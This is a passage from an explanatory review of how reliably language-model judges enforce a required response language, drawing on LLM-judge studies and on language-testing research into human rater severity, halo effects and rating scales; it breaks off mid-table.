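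Some older evidence suggests that a specialised judge preferred English. Son and colleagues compared Prometheus 2, a model tuned for judging mainly on English data, with the Mistral model it was built from. Responses that only Prometheus 2 misjudged contained 766 English characters on average, compared with 673 for those that only Mistral misjudged. The researchers interpreted this as a preference for longer English strings, but the gap is modest and could partly reflect differences in the length or difficulty of the responses.

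A difference in set-up probably explains why these results seem to contradict the finding that English gets some of the lowest scores. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, each judge saw one language at a time, so its scores could be more generous in some languages even though it never compared them directly. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, the judge saw an answer in English next to one in another language and had to decide which was right. Both teams found that the judge's familiarity with a language explained only part of the effect.

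*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) reports a medical case closer to the mortgage example. The team used HealthBench, a set of health conversations with written grading criteria, to evaluate models they had trained. In exploratory checks, English responses to Spanish prompts often scored higher than Spanish responses. All the criteria were in English. When the team translated them into Spanish, the average grade of the Spanish responses rose.

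Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge may have partly rewarded responses for being in the same language as the criteria, so they used only the English prompts for their main results. They report the observation in a few sentences of an appendix, without scores or the number of cases, so it can't show how large the effect is. The English responses might also have been medically better, since many models are stronger in English. That could explain part of the original gap, but not why translating the criteria raised the Spanish grades.

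If the Spanish-speaking patients expected answers in Spanish, the judge didn't deduct enough from the English answers to make them score lower than the Spanish ones, and the English criteria may have lowered the Spanish answers' scores. The scores alone don't show how much each fault contributed.

### How a language preference can hide a miss

Suppose two answers to the mortgage question have the same content, but one is in Spanish and the other is in English. A judge deducts *d* points for breaking the language requirement and adds *b* points to any English text, whatever the user asked for. If the judge prefers Spanish, *b* is negative.

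The compliant answer leads by *d* − *b* points if the user asked for Spanish and by *d* + *b* if the user asked for English. The table gives both leads for four invented judges.

| Judge | *d* | *b* | Lead when Spanish is required | Lead when English is required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforces the requirement, no preference | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ignores the requirement, no preference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
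| Ignores the requirement, prefers Spanish | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Deducts a little, prefers English | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose a tester tries only requests for Spanish. The third judge appears to enforce the requirement because its preference puts the Spanish answer first every time, but it never checks the language. The fourth judge scores both answers equally, so it appears to ignore the language, although it detected the violation and took off a point. Requests for English reverse these impressions, because the third judge then ranks the wrong answer first and the fourth ranks the right one first.

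Testing both directions separates the two faults. The deduction *d* is half the sum of the two leads, and the language preference *b* is half their difference. For the third judge, leads of 1 and −1 give a deduction of zero and a one-point preference for Spanish. Real judges won't follow such a simple formula, especially near the top of a scale, where there is no room to add points. The comparison still works as long as the content stays the same.

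A judge can also miss a violation even when it scores the compliant answer higher. If the prompt asks for Spanish and the judge gives the Spanish answer 9 and the English one 8, a ranking test counts this as a success, but the English answer still clears a pass mark of 7.

### Direct evidence on current judges

None of these studies measures how often a current judge that has been told which language to require still passes an answer wholly in the wrong language. Chen and colleagues gave their judge that instruction, but they printed only one case, and the judge was GPT-3.5. The 2026 studies use newer models, but they measure preferences between languages or changes in score, not how often a judge misses a stated requirement.

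Ponce, Gete and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Instruction Responses in a Low-Resource Language*, came closer to the question by adding a category for language consistency and grammaticality to a Basque evaluation. They found fairly poor correlations between judges and humans, and among the judges. But because the category combines two things, a low correlation doesn't show which one the judges got wrong. An answer in perfect Spanish, for example, would be grammatical but inconsistent with a request for Basque.

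Some evaluators deliberately leave language out of the judge's task. Under the rubric in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), the judge should not penalise an answer in another language if its central fact is correct, and language compliance is recorded under a separate label. A high score for a wrong-language answer is therefore intended. The score would be misleading only if someone used it to measure whether the model had followed the whole request.

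In SEQUOR, judges caught about 98% of violations when they had one constraint to check and the writing model had broken it on purpose. An answer entirely in the wrong language is at least as obvious as most of those violations. The results therefore tentatively suggest that a current judge would probably catch nearly all such answers if it had to give a separate verdict on a stated language requirement. This is less certain when the judge gives only an overall score, when the user's language merely implies the requirement, or when the violation is a few words in an otherwise compliant answer.

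## Where in the judging process a violation is lost

Five things must happen for a judge to fail the English answer to the mortgage question. The judge must receive the requirement for Spanish, pick it out from the rest of the prompt, detect that the answer is in English, conclude that the answer breaks the requirement, and lower the score enough to matter. A failure at any step can produce the same 9 out of 10.

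| Step that fails | What happens to the mortgage violation | Evidence that judges fail this way |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the requirement | The prompt leaves out the request for Spanish, or the rubric excludes language | Certain wherever a prompt is written this way |
| Picking it out | The request is in the prompt, but the judge doesn't check it | Experiments point to this but changed more than one thing at once |
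| Seeing the breach | The judge is wrong about what the answer contains | Experiments on letters and missing content; conjecture for whole answers in the wrong language |
| Applying the rule | The judge recognises the breach and passes the answer | Individual cases; frequency unknown for hard constraints |
| Weighing the breach | The judge takes off too little | Experiments on tone and factual errors; conjecture for language |

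### Requirements that never reach the judge

Suppose a bank's system prompt requires its chatbot to answer every customer in Spanish, and a customer writes in English. The pairwise prompt from Zheng and colleagues, reprinted in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), has the judge assess responses "to the user question displayed below" and doesn't mention a system prompt. If the evaluator copies only the customer's question into the judge's prompt, an English answer looks compliant, so even a perfect judge would pass it.

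A rubric can also exclude a requirement on purpose. The rubric in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* excludes response language, although the judge's prompt names the requested language. Human reviewers checked 972 of the responses and found that 15.4% were in another language and 9.5% were in a mixture of languages. A developer who copied the rubric without the study's separate language label would have no record of the violations in about a quarter of the responses.

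The judge prompt in *A Judge-free LLM Open-ended Generation Benchmark Based on the Distributional Hypothesis* (2025) specifies Japanese as the expected language. It tells the judge to deduct points for other languages and to reserve the lowest mark for responses with no Japanese at all. Responses that contain only code or calculation results are exempt.

Stating the requirement rules out only this first kind of loss. GPT-3.5 also had a language rule in its prompt but still gave full marks to the English answer about wedding planning.

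### Requirements the judge does not pick out

Wen and colleagues had judges rank responses to the same instruction using checklist judging and overall judging. In overall judging, the judge compared two whole responses at a time and had to find the constraints itself. The table shows how well each ranking matched the human labels, measured by Kendall's tau (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relationship and −1 is the reverse order).

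| Judge | Single message: checklist / overall | Longer conversation: checklist / overall | System prompt: checklist / overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.561 / 0.589 | 0.599 / 0.460 | 0.555 / 0.489 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.523 / 0.521 | 0.510 / 0.438 | 0.523 / 0.410 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.429 / 0.359 | 0.428 / 0.263 | 0.409 / 0.189 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.359 / 0.397 | 0.412 / 0.257 | 0.415 / 0.208 |

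When the whole instruction was in one message, three of these four judges did about as well or better without the checklist. All four did worse without it when constraints could come from earlier in the conversation or from a system prompt. We would expect this if judges have trouble finding constraints scattered across the prompt, and Wen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the checklist judge assessed one response at a time while the overall judge compared pairs. The checklist also helps when a system prompt and a user disagree, because it settles whose instruction counts.

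### Breaches the judge cannot see reliably

Language models process text as tokens, which are often whole words or large parts of words, so they cannot directly access individual letters. In *Large Language Models Lack Understanding of Character Composition of Words*, Shin and Kaneko (2024) asked four models to count particular letters or types of letter. The models were right 51% to 63% of the time, compared with 98% for people. When the models counted words instead, they were right 91% to 98% of the time.

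These results come from old models doing tasks other than judging. They help explain why an early judge might have missed a breach of a character limit, but they are weak evidence about current judges. In IF-RewardBench, numerical constraints were among those judges handled best.

Missing content is also difficult to judge because no passage in the response shows the fault. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) introduced one type of fault at a time into good summaries and similar texts, then compared GPT-3.5's scores before and after. Deleting a sentence lowered the informativeness score by only 0.11 points on average, while spelling mistakes, which remove no information, lowered it by 0.61.

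*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports a similar problem in a newer judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which failed to point out missing warnings and disclaimers although its prompt told it to. In one example, it labelled a Hindi response unsafe for lacking warnings but passed the English original, which had none either. The researchers read a sample of judgments by hand and concluded that the judge was better at detecting appropriate content than at identifying omissions, but they give no miss rate.

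An answer entirely in the wrong language is probably not lost at this point, because every sentence shows the breach.

### Breaches the judge sees and passes

A judge can describe a violation correctly and still pass the response if it applies its guideline literally. Under a guideline to fail any answer that makes a false statement about mortgages, the judge might write that the user wanted Spanish and received English, note that the answer contains no false statements, and pass it. An off-topic answer about car loans would also pass for the same reason. Whether the judge or the guideline is at fault depends on what the evaluator meant to measure, but either way the reported number of violations will be too low.

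Judges differ in how literally they read rules. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) asked models to check emotional-support dialogues against rules for the counsellor, some of which had exceptions. In 36 test cases, the client only hinted at the situation that triggered the exception, so a literal reading and the intended reading led to different verdicts. The models' verdicts matched the literal reading 43% to 92% of the time, depending on the model and the language of the rubric.

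A judge can also apply a rule backwards. In one of Han and Kim's cases, a Korean rule was that the counsellor does not finish the final turn without summarising. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that the counsellor had summarised the conversation, then marked the rule as violated. This was a false alarm, but the same mistake could turn a real violation into a pass.

Judges seem to rarely give explanations that openly contradict their verdicts, at least when comparing responses for general quality. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge which response each explanation supported, without seeing the instruction or the responses. When the judge had disagreed with the human preference, the explanation supported the judge's verdict in 87% of cases and the human preference in only 2%. Most of the rest were unclear.

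This result doesn't give a rate for hard constraints, because the judges were comparing qualities such as relevance and naturalness. An explanation can also mention a breach and still support a pass. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) uses a more direct method for code, in which a second model, GPT-4o, checks each verdict against its explanation and flags cases where the verdict is "yes" but the explanation gives reasons why the code doesn't meet the requirements. Evaluators could count contradictions about language or format in the same way.

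### How rubric wording and language change the verdict

Han and Kim's main experiment tested whether the phrasing of a rule affects the verdict. They wrote each of 12 criteria in four ways, in both Korean and English: as a plain requirement, as a negated sentence with the same meaning, as a requirement with a condition, and as a requirement followed by an equivalent exception. Six low-cost models from three companies judged 60 translated dialogues and 144 short constructed ones.

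If a model gives different verdicts on two wordings with the same meaning, at least one verdict is wrong. The verdicts differed in 11% to 15% of the comparisons on Korean dialogues, so at least 5.5% to 7.5% of the verdicts were wrong. The true error rate could be much higher, because a model that makes the same mistake on both wordings looks consistent.

Models from different companies also agreed less when the rubric and judging instructions were in Korean (kappa 0.687) than when they were in English (0.745). The gap was widest for negated rules in the constructed dialogues, where kappa was 0.78 in English and 0.51 in Korean. Giving each rule an example of a compliant response and a non-compliant one did not close the gap between the languages.

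The problem may be smaller in stronger judges. Han and Kim ran Claude Opus 5.5 separately, with reasoning turned on. It changed its verdict between the plain and negated wordings in only 3.5% of the constructed Korean dialogues when the rubrics were in Korean, and in none when they were in English. The study had no human labels, so it measures consistency rather than accuracy. Claude wrote all the rules, and nobody reviewed them before the experiment, so the plain and negated versions of some rules may differ slightly in meaning.

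If a response must be in Spanish, "The answer is in Spanish" is therefore a safer rule than "The answer is not in a language other than Spanish".

Some judges hardly respond to a rule's meaning. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the criteria for a set of medical answers without changing the answers. The judge should have reversed every verdict, but it did so for only 16.8% of answers from one model and 32.2% of those from another. In a second test, it judged pairs of answers, one written to satisfy a criterion and the other to violate it, and gave the expected opposite verdicts for 37.7% of the pairs. A classifier that saw only the rubric predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance.

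The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and another small model wrote the reversed criteria and the paired answers. Some pairs may not have been true opposites, although the researchers checked them. Larger judges caught about 98% of deliberate violations in SEQUOR, so these figures are a poor guide to how stronger judges perform.

### Breaches that count for too little

When a judge gives one overall score, that score depends on how heavily the judge weights each fault. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, asked judges for an overall preference and for separate preferences on five criteria, without saying how to weight them. Across the models they evaluated, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness.

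These correlations don't prove that style determined the overall score. The same judge produced every score, so a good overall impression may have raised the style score, as in the halo effect in human raters. Most models also had nearly identical safety scores, which makes a high correlation with safety less likely.

The team's second experiment is stronger evidence because it altered all of one model's responses and measured how far the model's score fell, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Changing one important fact in each response lowered the score by 13%, while a sarcastic rewrite that was supposed to keep the facts lowered it by 96%. Compressing the responses lowered it by 63%, although conciseness was one of the criteria. The sarcasm affected the whole response and the error only one fact, so the changes weren't equal in size. Even so, the judge treated a serious factual error as a fairly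 small fault without being instructed to.

More recent judges of research ideas also give style too much influence. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) found that four general-purpose judges were sensitive to an idea's presentation and poor at detecting differences in substance. Presentation affected their clarity scores most and their feasibility scores second most, although feasibility should depend on the idea rather than the writing.

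Telling a judge what to consider may not change its scores much. Hu and colleagues found that grammatical errors and contradictions lowered GPT-3.5's scores for unrelated qualities, even when the researchers left the criterion blank. More detailed definitions made little difference, and explicitly telling the model to use only the given criterion helped only slightly and unreliably. GPT-4 was even more sensitive to irrelevant errors. Chehbouni and colleagues treat this as a problem of discriminant validity, meaning that a score for one quality partly measures another.

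The English mortgage answer is fluent and accurate, so a judge with these tendencies could take off only one point for the language and still give it a 9. This is a plausible explanation for some misses, but neither Feuer and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tested answers in the wrong language.

### The conjecture that judges read for meaning

Another possible explanation is that judges assess an answer's meaning and overlook its language. A model that understands English and Spanish equally well might compare the answer's content with the question and find nothing missing. In Yin's study, judges declared many ties between English answers and their Chinese translations, which fits this explanation, but they had no language requirement to enforce.

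The experiments with planted faults are evidence against the simplest version of the conjecture. Judges deduct many points for sarcasm and spelling mistakes, even though both leave most of a response's meaning intact. Judges clearly react to form, at least when something about it is unpleasant or incorrect.

The conjecture may still hold in a narrower form, in which judges overlook the language of a text when the text is fluent and correct. Researchers could test this by comparing how often judges miss a wrong language with how often they miss an equally visible violation, such as an answer written entirely in lower case when the user asked for normal capitals. The conjecture would be more convincing if judges caught the lower case but missed the language, whereas if they missed both, the cause would probably be more general.

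### Four questions that help locate the loss

A tester can narrow down the cause of a miss by asking the judge four questions in separate calls, so that one answer can't influence the next.

1. Which language did the instructions require? The judge sees the instructions and rubric from the original prompt but not the response.
2. Which language is the response in? The judge sees only the response.
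3. Does the response's language match the required one? The judge sees both.
4. What score does the response deserve? The judge sees the original prompt, unchanged.

The correct replies for the mortgage answer are Spanish, English, no, and a score below the pass mark. The table shows what a passing score means given different answers to the other questions.

| Required language | Response language | Match? | What a passing score then suggests |
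|---|---|---|---|
| None or wrong | English | Yes or no | The requirement is missing from the prompt, or the judge didn't pick it out |
| Spanish | Wrong | Yes or no | The judge can't reliably identify the response's language |
| Spanish | English | Yes | The judge can identify both languages but compares them wrongly |
| Spanish | English | No | The judge can detect the breach, but the scoring prompt or the judge's scoring loses it |

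The tester should read the original prompt before interpreting the answers. If the prompt doesn't include the request for Spanish, the judge could not have enforced it. If the rubric says to ignore language, a judge that follows its instructions should produce the last pattern.

When a judge misses a language violation while scoring but identifies the language correctly when asked directly, there are still several possible causes. The direct question may prompt a check that the judge never made while scoring, so a correct answer shows only that the judge is able to make that check. If the explanation given with the original score doesn't mention language, the judge may never have picked out the requirement.

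If the explanation does mention that the response is in English, the tester can have the judge score a Spanish version with the same content. Equal scores suggest that the judge detected the violation but didn't lower the score for it. If the English version scores lower but still passes, the judge probably gave the violation too little weight. The tester should also repeat the comparison with a request for English, to rule out a general language preference.

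The tester needs a strict rule for what counts as mentioning the violation. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses one for errors that researchers planted in answers. A second model checks whether the judge's explanation identifies the specific error, and it gives no credit for finding a different error or saying only that one answer is better. By the same standard, "does not fully follow the instructions" wouldn't show that a judge had noticed the answer was in English.

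None of these studies put all four questions to a judge, so it is unknown how well the questions separate the causes in practice. One answer to each question isn't enough, because judges can change their verdicts when they see the same prompt again. When Han and Kim repeated requests three times, agreement between the runs ranged from 0.74 to 0.97 across models, measured by a version of kappa for more than two sets of verdicts.

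Assessing each criterion in a separate call can also reduce judges' agreement with human preferences. Mikhailov and colleagues found that when judges explained each verdict, their average F1 across the three possible verdicts (first response, second response or tie) was 3.0 points lower with separate calls than when they assessed all the criteria together. Without explanations, the difference was only 0.2 points.

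## What language testing has learned about human raters

Language exams dealt with inconsistent grading long before anyone used language models as judges. A machine can mark a multiple-choice test from an answer key, but an essay or interview needs a rater, a person who marks it against a rubric. Since the early 1980s, exams have put more weight on writing and speaking, so results depend more on raters. Two trained raters can apply the same rubric to the same essay and still give different marks, and those marks may decide who gets a university place or a visa.

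*Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Thomas Eckes's introduction for the Council of Europe, uses data from TestDaF, a German-language exam for applicants to German universities. Eighteen trained raters marked essays by 307 examinees, with two raters placing each essay at one of four levels (below 3, 3, 4 or 5). Across 14 pairs of raters, the two raters gave the same level to between 10% and 70% of the essays, and most pairs agreed on 40% to 60%.

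### Severity, central tendency and halo

Severity is a rater's systematic tendency to mark lower than others do, and leniency is the opposite. A rater with central tendency overuses the middle of the scale. The halo effect is a tendency to let an overall impression, or one trait, influence the marks for other traits. The psychologist Edward Thorndike introduced the term in 1920, according to *Detecting Halo Effects across Rubric Criteria in L2 Writing Assessment*.

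Suppose two essays deserve the marks in the first row of this table, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rater | Essay A: content / grammar | Essay B: content / grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 6 / 4 | 4 / 2 |
| Severe | 5 / 3 | 3 / 1 |
| Central tendency | 5 / 4 | 4 / 3 |
| Halo | 5 / 5 | 3 / 3 |

The severe rater takes a point off every mark but still ranks the essays correctly. The rater with central tendency gives marks too close to the middle of the scale, which makes the two essays look more alike than they are. The rater with a halo effect gives each essay the correct average, so someone who checked only the averages would miss the error, which is that the marks no longer show that each essay's grammar is weaker than its content.

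Agreement between raters can also mislead. In the TestDaF data, Raters 13 and 03 agreed on only 24% of the essays they shared, and Rater 03 gave the higher level on all the others. They ranked the essays fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.66, so most of the disagreement came from a difference in severity. Raters 13 and 16 agreed on 60%, one of the highest rates, but they were also the two harshest raters in the group. Eckes calls this the agreement–accuracy paradox. Exam organisers can check for this kind of shared bias by having raters score papers that already have agreed scores and comparing the results.

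### The many-facet Rasch model

A rater's average mark depends partly on severity and partly on which essays the rater happened to receive. The many-facet Rasch model separates the two. A facet is anything that systematically affects the mark, such as the examinee, the criterion or the rater. In the TestDaF analysis, the model is:

ln(P(k) / P(k−1)) = θ − β − α − τ(k)

P(k) is the probability that the examinee receives level k, and the left side is the log-odds of receiving level k rather than level k−1. On the right, θ is the examinee's ability, β is the difficulty of the criterion, α is the rater's severity, and τ(k) is the threshold between levels k−1 and k. All of these terms are in logits. One extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of the higher level by about 2.7, and one extra logit of severity divides them by the same amount.

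Suppose an examinee has an ability of 1, a criterion has a difficulty of 0, and the three thresholds are −3, 0 and 3. In *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, Eckes and Jin (2022) estimated thresholds close to these for the same essays. Rater 13 had a severity of 2.09, so the log-odds of a 4 over a 3 are 1 − 0 − 2.09 − 0 = −1.09. The odds are about 0.34, so a 3 is roughly three times as likely as a 4. Rater 03 had a severity of −2.01, so the log-odds are 3.01 and a 4 is about 20 times as likely as a 3.

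Repeating the calculation for each threshold and scaling the results to add up to 100% gives the chance of each level. The last column counts "below 3" as 2.

| Rater | Below 3 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Expected level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 13 (severity 2.09) | 10% | 67% | 23% | 0.4% | 3.1 |
| Average rater (severity 0) | 0.4% | 24% | 66% | 9% | 3.8 |
| Rater 03 (severity −2.01) | under 0.1% | 2% | 49% | 49% | 4.5 |

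The essay would probably get a 3 from Rater 13 and a 4 or 5 from Rater 03.

A program estimates abilities, difficulties, severities and thresholds together from the marks. It can compare raters only if shared essays link them, so one TestDaF rater also marked two essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles.

Exam organisers can then calculate a fair score, which is the mark expected from a rater of average severity. This correction can change an examinee's level. One examinee's marks averaged 4.33, which rounds to level 4, but the ability estimate was 5.38 logits, above the 3.76-logit threshold for level 5.

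The correction works because severity shifts all of a rater's marks in the same direction, but it wouldn't recover a missed violation. Suppose a rater marks normally but never checks whether an essay is in the required language. The rater's severity is close to average, so the model barely adjusts the marks, and an essay in the wrong language keeps its high mark. Extended versions of the model include a term for how one rater treats one criterion. This term could reveal unusual leniency about language if the rubric has a separate mark for it. But the model compares raters with each other, so it won't detect the mistake if they all overlook the language.

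### Experiments on the halo effect

Researchers can also test human raters for halo directly by planting faults in essays. In one experiment, 51 trainee English teachers each marked two strong and two weak argumentative essays by secondary-school students. Each essay had two versions, with either one or seven spelling or punctuation errors per 100 words. The trainees gave each essay an overall mark and seven separate marks, only one of which was for spelling and punctuation.

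The extra errors lowered the marks for five of the other six traits: paragraph organisation, support for arguments, grammar, vocabulary and task completion. Only the mark for the introduction and conclusion held steady. Some of the drop may have been justified, since a misspelled word can also look like a vocabulary mistake. That doesn't explain the lower mark for paragraph organisation, which was the same in both versions.

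The researchers repeated the test with 66 trainees and warned 30 of them that spelling errors strongly influence how teachers judge a text. The other 36 read only a general request to be balanced and fair. This time, the errors lowered the marks for all six traits unrelated to spelling. The specific warning reduced the effect on support for arguments, vocabulary and task completion, but did not significantly reduce it on the other three.

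The order in which raters consider the criteria may also matter. Eleven newly trained Korean raters marked 30 essays three times, with at least a week between sessions. They saw one criterion at a time and couldn't go back. The criteria appeared in the order content, organisation, vocabulary and language use in one session, in reverse order in another, and in random order in the third.

The analysis used a separation index, which measures how far apart the criteria are in difficulty relative to measurement error. Halo lowers the index because it makes the marks for different criteria more alike. The index was 4.7 in the standard order, 4.4 in the reverse order and 6.4 in the random order. Both fixed orders put content next to organisation and vocabulary next to language use, so a rater's impression of one criterion could easily carry over to the one beside it.

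The practical difference was small. In every session, the average marks for the four criteria were within about half a point of each other on a seven-point scale. The index also doesn't show which marks were more accurate. It rose in the random order partly because raters marked organisation more harshly there, and those harsher marks may or may not have been accurate.

### True and illusory halo

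An unbiased rater can give an examinee similar marks for different skills. Someone with a large vocabulary in a foreign language often has good grammar too, so an accurate rater will give many examinees similar marks for both. Researchers call this true halo, and call similarity that comes from the rater's bias illusory halo.

Eckes and Jin used a version of the Rasch model that sorts raters into two classes, ordinary and halo, and estimates the probability that each rater belongs to the halo class. Each criterion keeps its own difficulty and thresholds for ordinary raters, but for halo raters the model replaces all the criteria with a single general one, as if the rater were giving the same overall judgement several times.

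It identified none of the 18 TestDaF raters with confidence. The highest probability was 0.74, with a standard error of 0.44. In a second set of data, 12 raters marked essays by 206 examinees on nine criteria, and three raters had probabilities of 0.95 or higher. Taking halo into account changed the examinees' ranks in this second set by less than one place on average.

These results are weak evidence that halo was rare. Most raters had marked only a few dozen essays, and many of the criteria were about equally difficult. When two criteria are equally difficult, even an unbiased rater will tend to give similar marks for both, so the model can't easily distinguish halo from unbiased marking. Rankings can also stay stable when halo distorts the marks for individual traits, as in the invented table.

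Other studies of experienced raters also found a halo effect in a minority of them. *Detecting Halo Effects across Rubric Criteria in L2 Writing Assessment* reports it in one of five raters of IELTS essays and describes an earlier study that found it in two of 15. The trainee teachers seem to have been more susceptible, but the experiments with them used planted errors, which are a more sensitive test than statistical analysis of ordinary marks.

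### How raters fit a rubric to their impression

Statistics can show that raters differ, but not what they were thinking. In *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, Lumley (2002) asked four experienced raters to think aloud as they marked 24 texts from an English test for people seeking permanent residence in Australia. The rubric had four categories, each scored from 0 to 5. About 89% of the raters' comments while scoring referred to features named in the rubric, so they appeared to be applying it as intended.

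In one task that came close to a hard constraint, examinees had to describe the house they would like to win in a competition. Two examinees instead argued why they deserved to win it.

The first rater gave both texts a 1 for task fulfilment, although she found the one she marked first completely comprehensible. The second also objected to both, but gave one a 2 and the other a 3, apparently because it was longer. The third didn't mention relevance and worried only about clarity. The fourth objected to just one text and gave it a 2 in every category, including grammar.

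The third rater did not necessarily miss two violations that the first caught. The raters' training had covered relevance, and the notes told them to be tolerant as long as a text had something to do with the topic, so a 1 may have been the mistake. Lumley also blames the task, which left room for different interpretations. The rubric made matters worse by combining relevance, clarity and vocabulary in one mark, so each rater had to decide how to mark a clear answer to the wrong question.

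Another text was hard to score because it was short. The third rater thought it matched the wording for level 4 but felt it didn't contain enough for a 4. No category covered the quantity of ideas, so she looked for somewhere else to take off marks and eventually lowered the presentation mark because of a couple of spelling errors.

Lumley concludes that raters often form an impression first and then use the rubric's wording to justify a mark. If so, a rater who cites a criterion may not have based the mark on it. Four raters are too few to say how common this is, and Lumley chose the texts because they had received surprising scores. Lumley (2001) also acknowledges, in *The process of the assessment of writing performance*, that thinking aloud is an imperfect record of thought.

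### Holistic, analytic and binary scales

Raters using a holistic scale give one mark for the whole performance, much as in overall judging, while those using an analytic scale give a separate mark for each trait. With either kind, raters usually have to choose the best-fitting description. Upshur and Turner (1995), in *Constructing rating scales for second language tests*, saw this matching as a weakness and proposed a binary scale, in which raters reach a mark by answering a series of yes-or-no questions.

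The developers of such a scale start with real performances and write questions that separate one level from the next. For explanations of a fixed-rate mortgage, the first question might be whether the explanation correctly says what stays fixed. If it does, the rater asks whether it also covers what happens when the fixed period ends, and gives a 4 for yes or a 3 for no. If the answer to the first question is no, a different question separates a 2 from a 1. The rater makes only two decisions and never has to weigh one paragraph-long description of a level against another.

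Park and Yan (2019), in *An investigation into rater performance with a holistic scale*, tried a binary analytic scale on a university's English placement test. Nine certified raters first marked 152 essays on a holistic scale. Each rater was fairly consistent, but agreement between raters was low. They then marked 200 essays on a binary scale derived from the holistic one, and another 100 on both scales. Agreement and consistency improved considerably with the binary scale, and the raters' comments suggested that it made the work less demanding.

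The binary scale both separated the traits and replaced levels with yes-or-no decisions. The raters had also had more practice by the second phase. A smaller study at a Turkish university helps separate the effects of the two scale changes because it compared a binary scale with an analytic one. Trained raters marked speaking samples from 30 learners and were more consistent with each other and with themselves on the binary scale.

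Both studies measured consistency, not accuracy. An English answer to the Spanish mortgage request could still get a yes to both questions above and score a 4, because neither question mentions language.

Binary scales remain uncommon. In 2019, more than 20 years after their introduction, Jeong noted that few people outside language assessment knew of them. One drawback is that developers write the questions for a particular task and group of examinees, so a new task may need a new scale.

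### What training changes

Exam organisers usually respond to disagreement by training raters, who study the rubric, practise on sample essays and discuss their marks. In *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, Cushing Weigle (1998) compared eight experienced and eight inexperienced raters before and after training, using essays from a university placement test. According to Park's summary in *An Investigation of an ESL Placement Test of Writing*, the training did more to make each rater's marking consistent than to make different raters give the same marks.

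Eckes (2005) cites research that found differences in severity within groups of raters that lasted over a three-year period. Even with the same training, some raters concentrate on vocabulary and sentence structure while others care more about correctness or fluency. Individual feedback doesn't seem to have a large effect on these differences either.

For this reason, the Council of Europe chapter endorses the modest aim of training each rater to be predictable and using the statistical model to adjust for the remaining differences in severity. This is sensible when one rater is simply harsher than another, but it is a poor solution when a rater predictably overlooks a requirement.

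Exam organisers can also change who marks what. *Two methods for the practical analysis of rating data* (2003), from the Dutch testing institute Cito, recommends assigning raters at random and withholding background information about the examinees. A more expensive option is to have a different rater mark each trait, so that a rater's mark for grammar can't influence their mark for content. Eckes and Jin describe evidence that this reduces illusory halo, but point out that one striking feature of an essay could still sway every rater.

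### Faults that spread and faults that good content hides

In most halo experiments, a visible fault lowers marks that it shouldn't affect. The mortgage example would require the opposite effect, with good content raising the mark for language or making the rater overlook the language. The definition of halo covers both directions, but evidence for one doesn't establish the other, since a rater who marks down an argument because of spelling mistakes has noticed the mistakes.

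The experiment with trainee teachers offers some evidence that good writing may have made errors seem less serious, which is the direction that matters here. Strong essays received higher marks for spelling and punctuation than weak essays with the same rates of those errors. The second experiment, with the same four essays, had the same result. However, the researchers didn't design the experiment to test this, and the errors in the weak essays may have been more distracting. The trainees also gave clearly lower spelling marks to the versions with more errors, so good content didn't completely hide the errors.

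Spelling is a matter of degree, so a rater's impression can easily shift the mark by a fraction of a point. Whether a response is in the required language leaves much less room for interpretation. Halo might turn a 3 for spelling into a 4 without being strong enough to make a rater record an English answer as Spanish. Raters who use a graded scale also seldom have to decide whether a response is in the required language. In the Australian test, a text with no comprehensible English words received a 0 by rule, and some exams give such responses a condition code, a label for responses that raters can't score on the rubric.

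Compensatory scoring, in which strength on one criterion makes up for failure on another, can also hide a fault, even without a halo effect. TestDaF averaged each essay's marks on three criteria and rounded the result. If an accurate rater gave an essay 5 for overall impression, 5 for language and "below 3" for treatment of the task, the examinee would receive level 4, because (5 + 5 + 2) / 3 = 4, even though the rater had noticed the failure and given it the lowest possible mark.

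## Whether language-model judges show the same rater effects

Human raters usually mark only some of an exam's essays, because marking takes time. Language-model judges can mark all of them several times, which makes it easier to separate a judge's rating tendencies from the quality of the essays it received. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used this advantage to test twelve judges for severity, halo and consistency.

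The judges marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 1,400 English school essays. Each judge marked every essay three times, except that one judge became unavailable before the English stage. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting any scores, and reported the hypotheses that failed.

### Severity and why correlation hides it

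The Portuguese essays had human scores from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored them 30 points above the human score and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below, a spread of 219 points. Yet the correlation with human scores was similar for all twelve judges, between 0.47 and 0.56.

A constant offset doesn't change the correlation, because correlation compares each score with the judge's own average, which shifts by the same amount. The table applies the two judges' offsets to three invented essays.

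| | Essay A | Essay B | Essay C | Correlation with human scores | Essays that reach 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 500 | 600 | 700 | – | 2 |
| Lenient judge (+30) | 530 | 630 | 730 | 1.0 | 2 |
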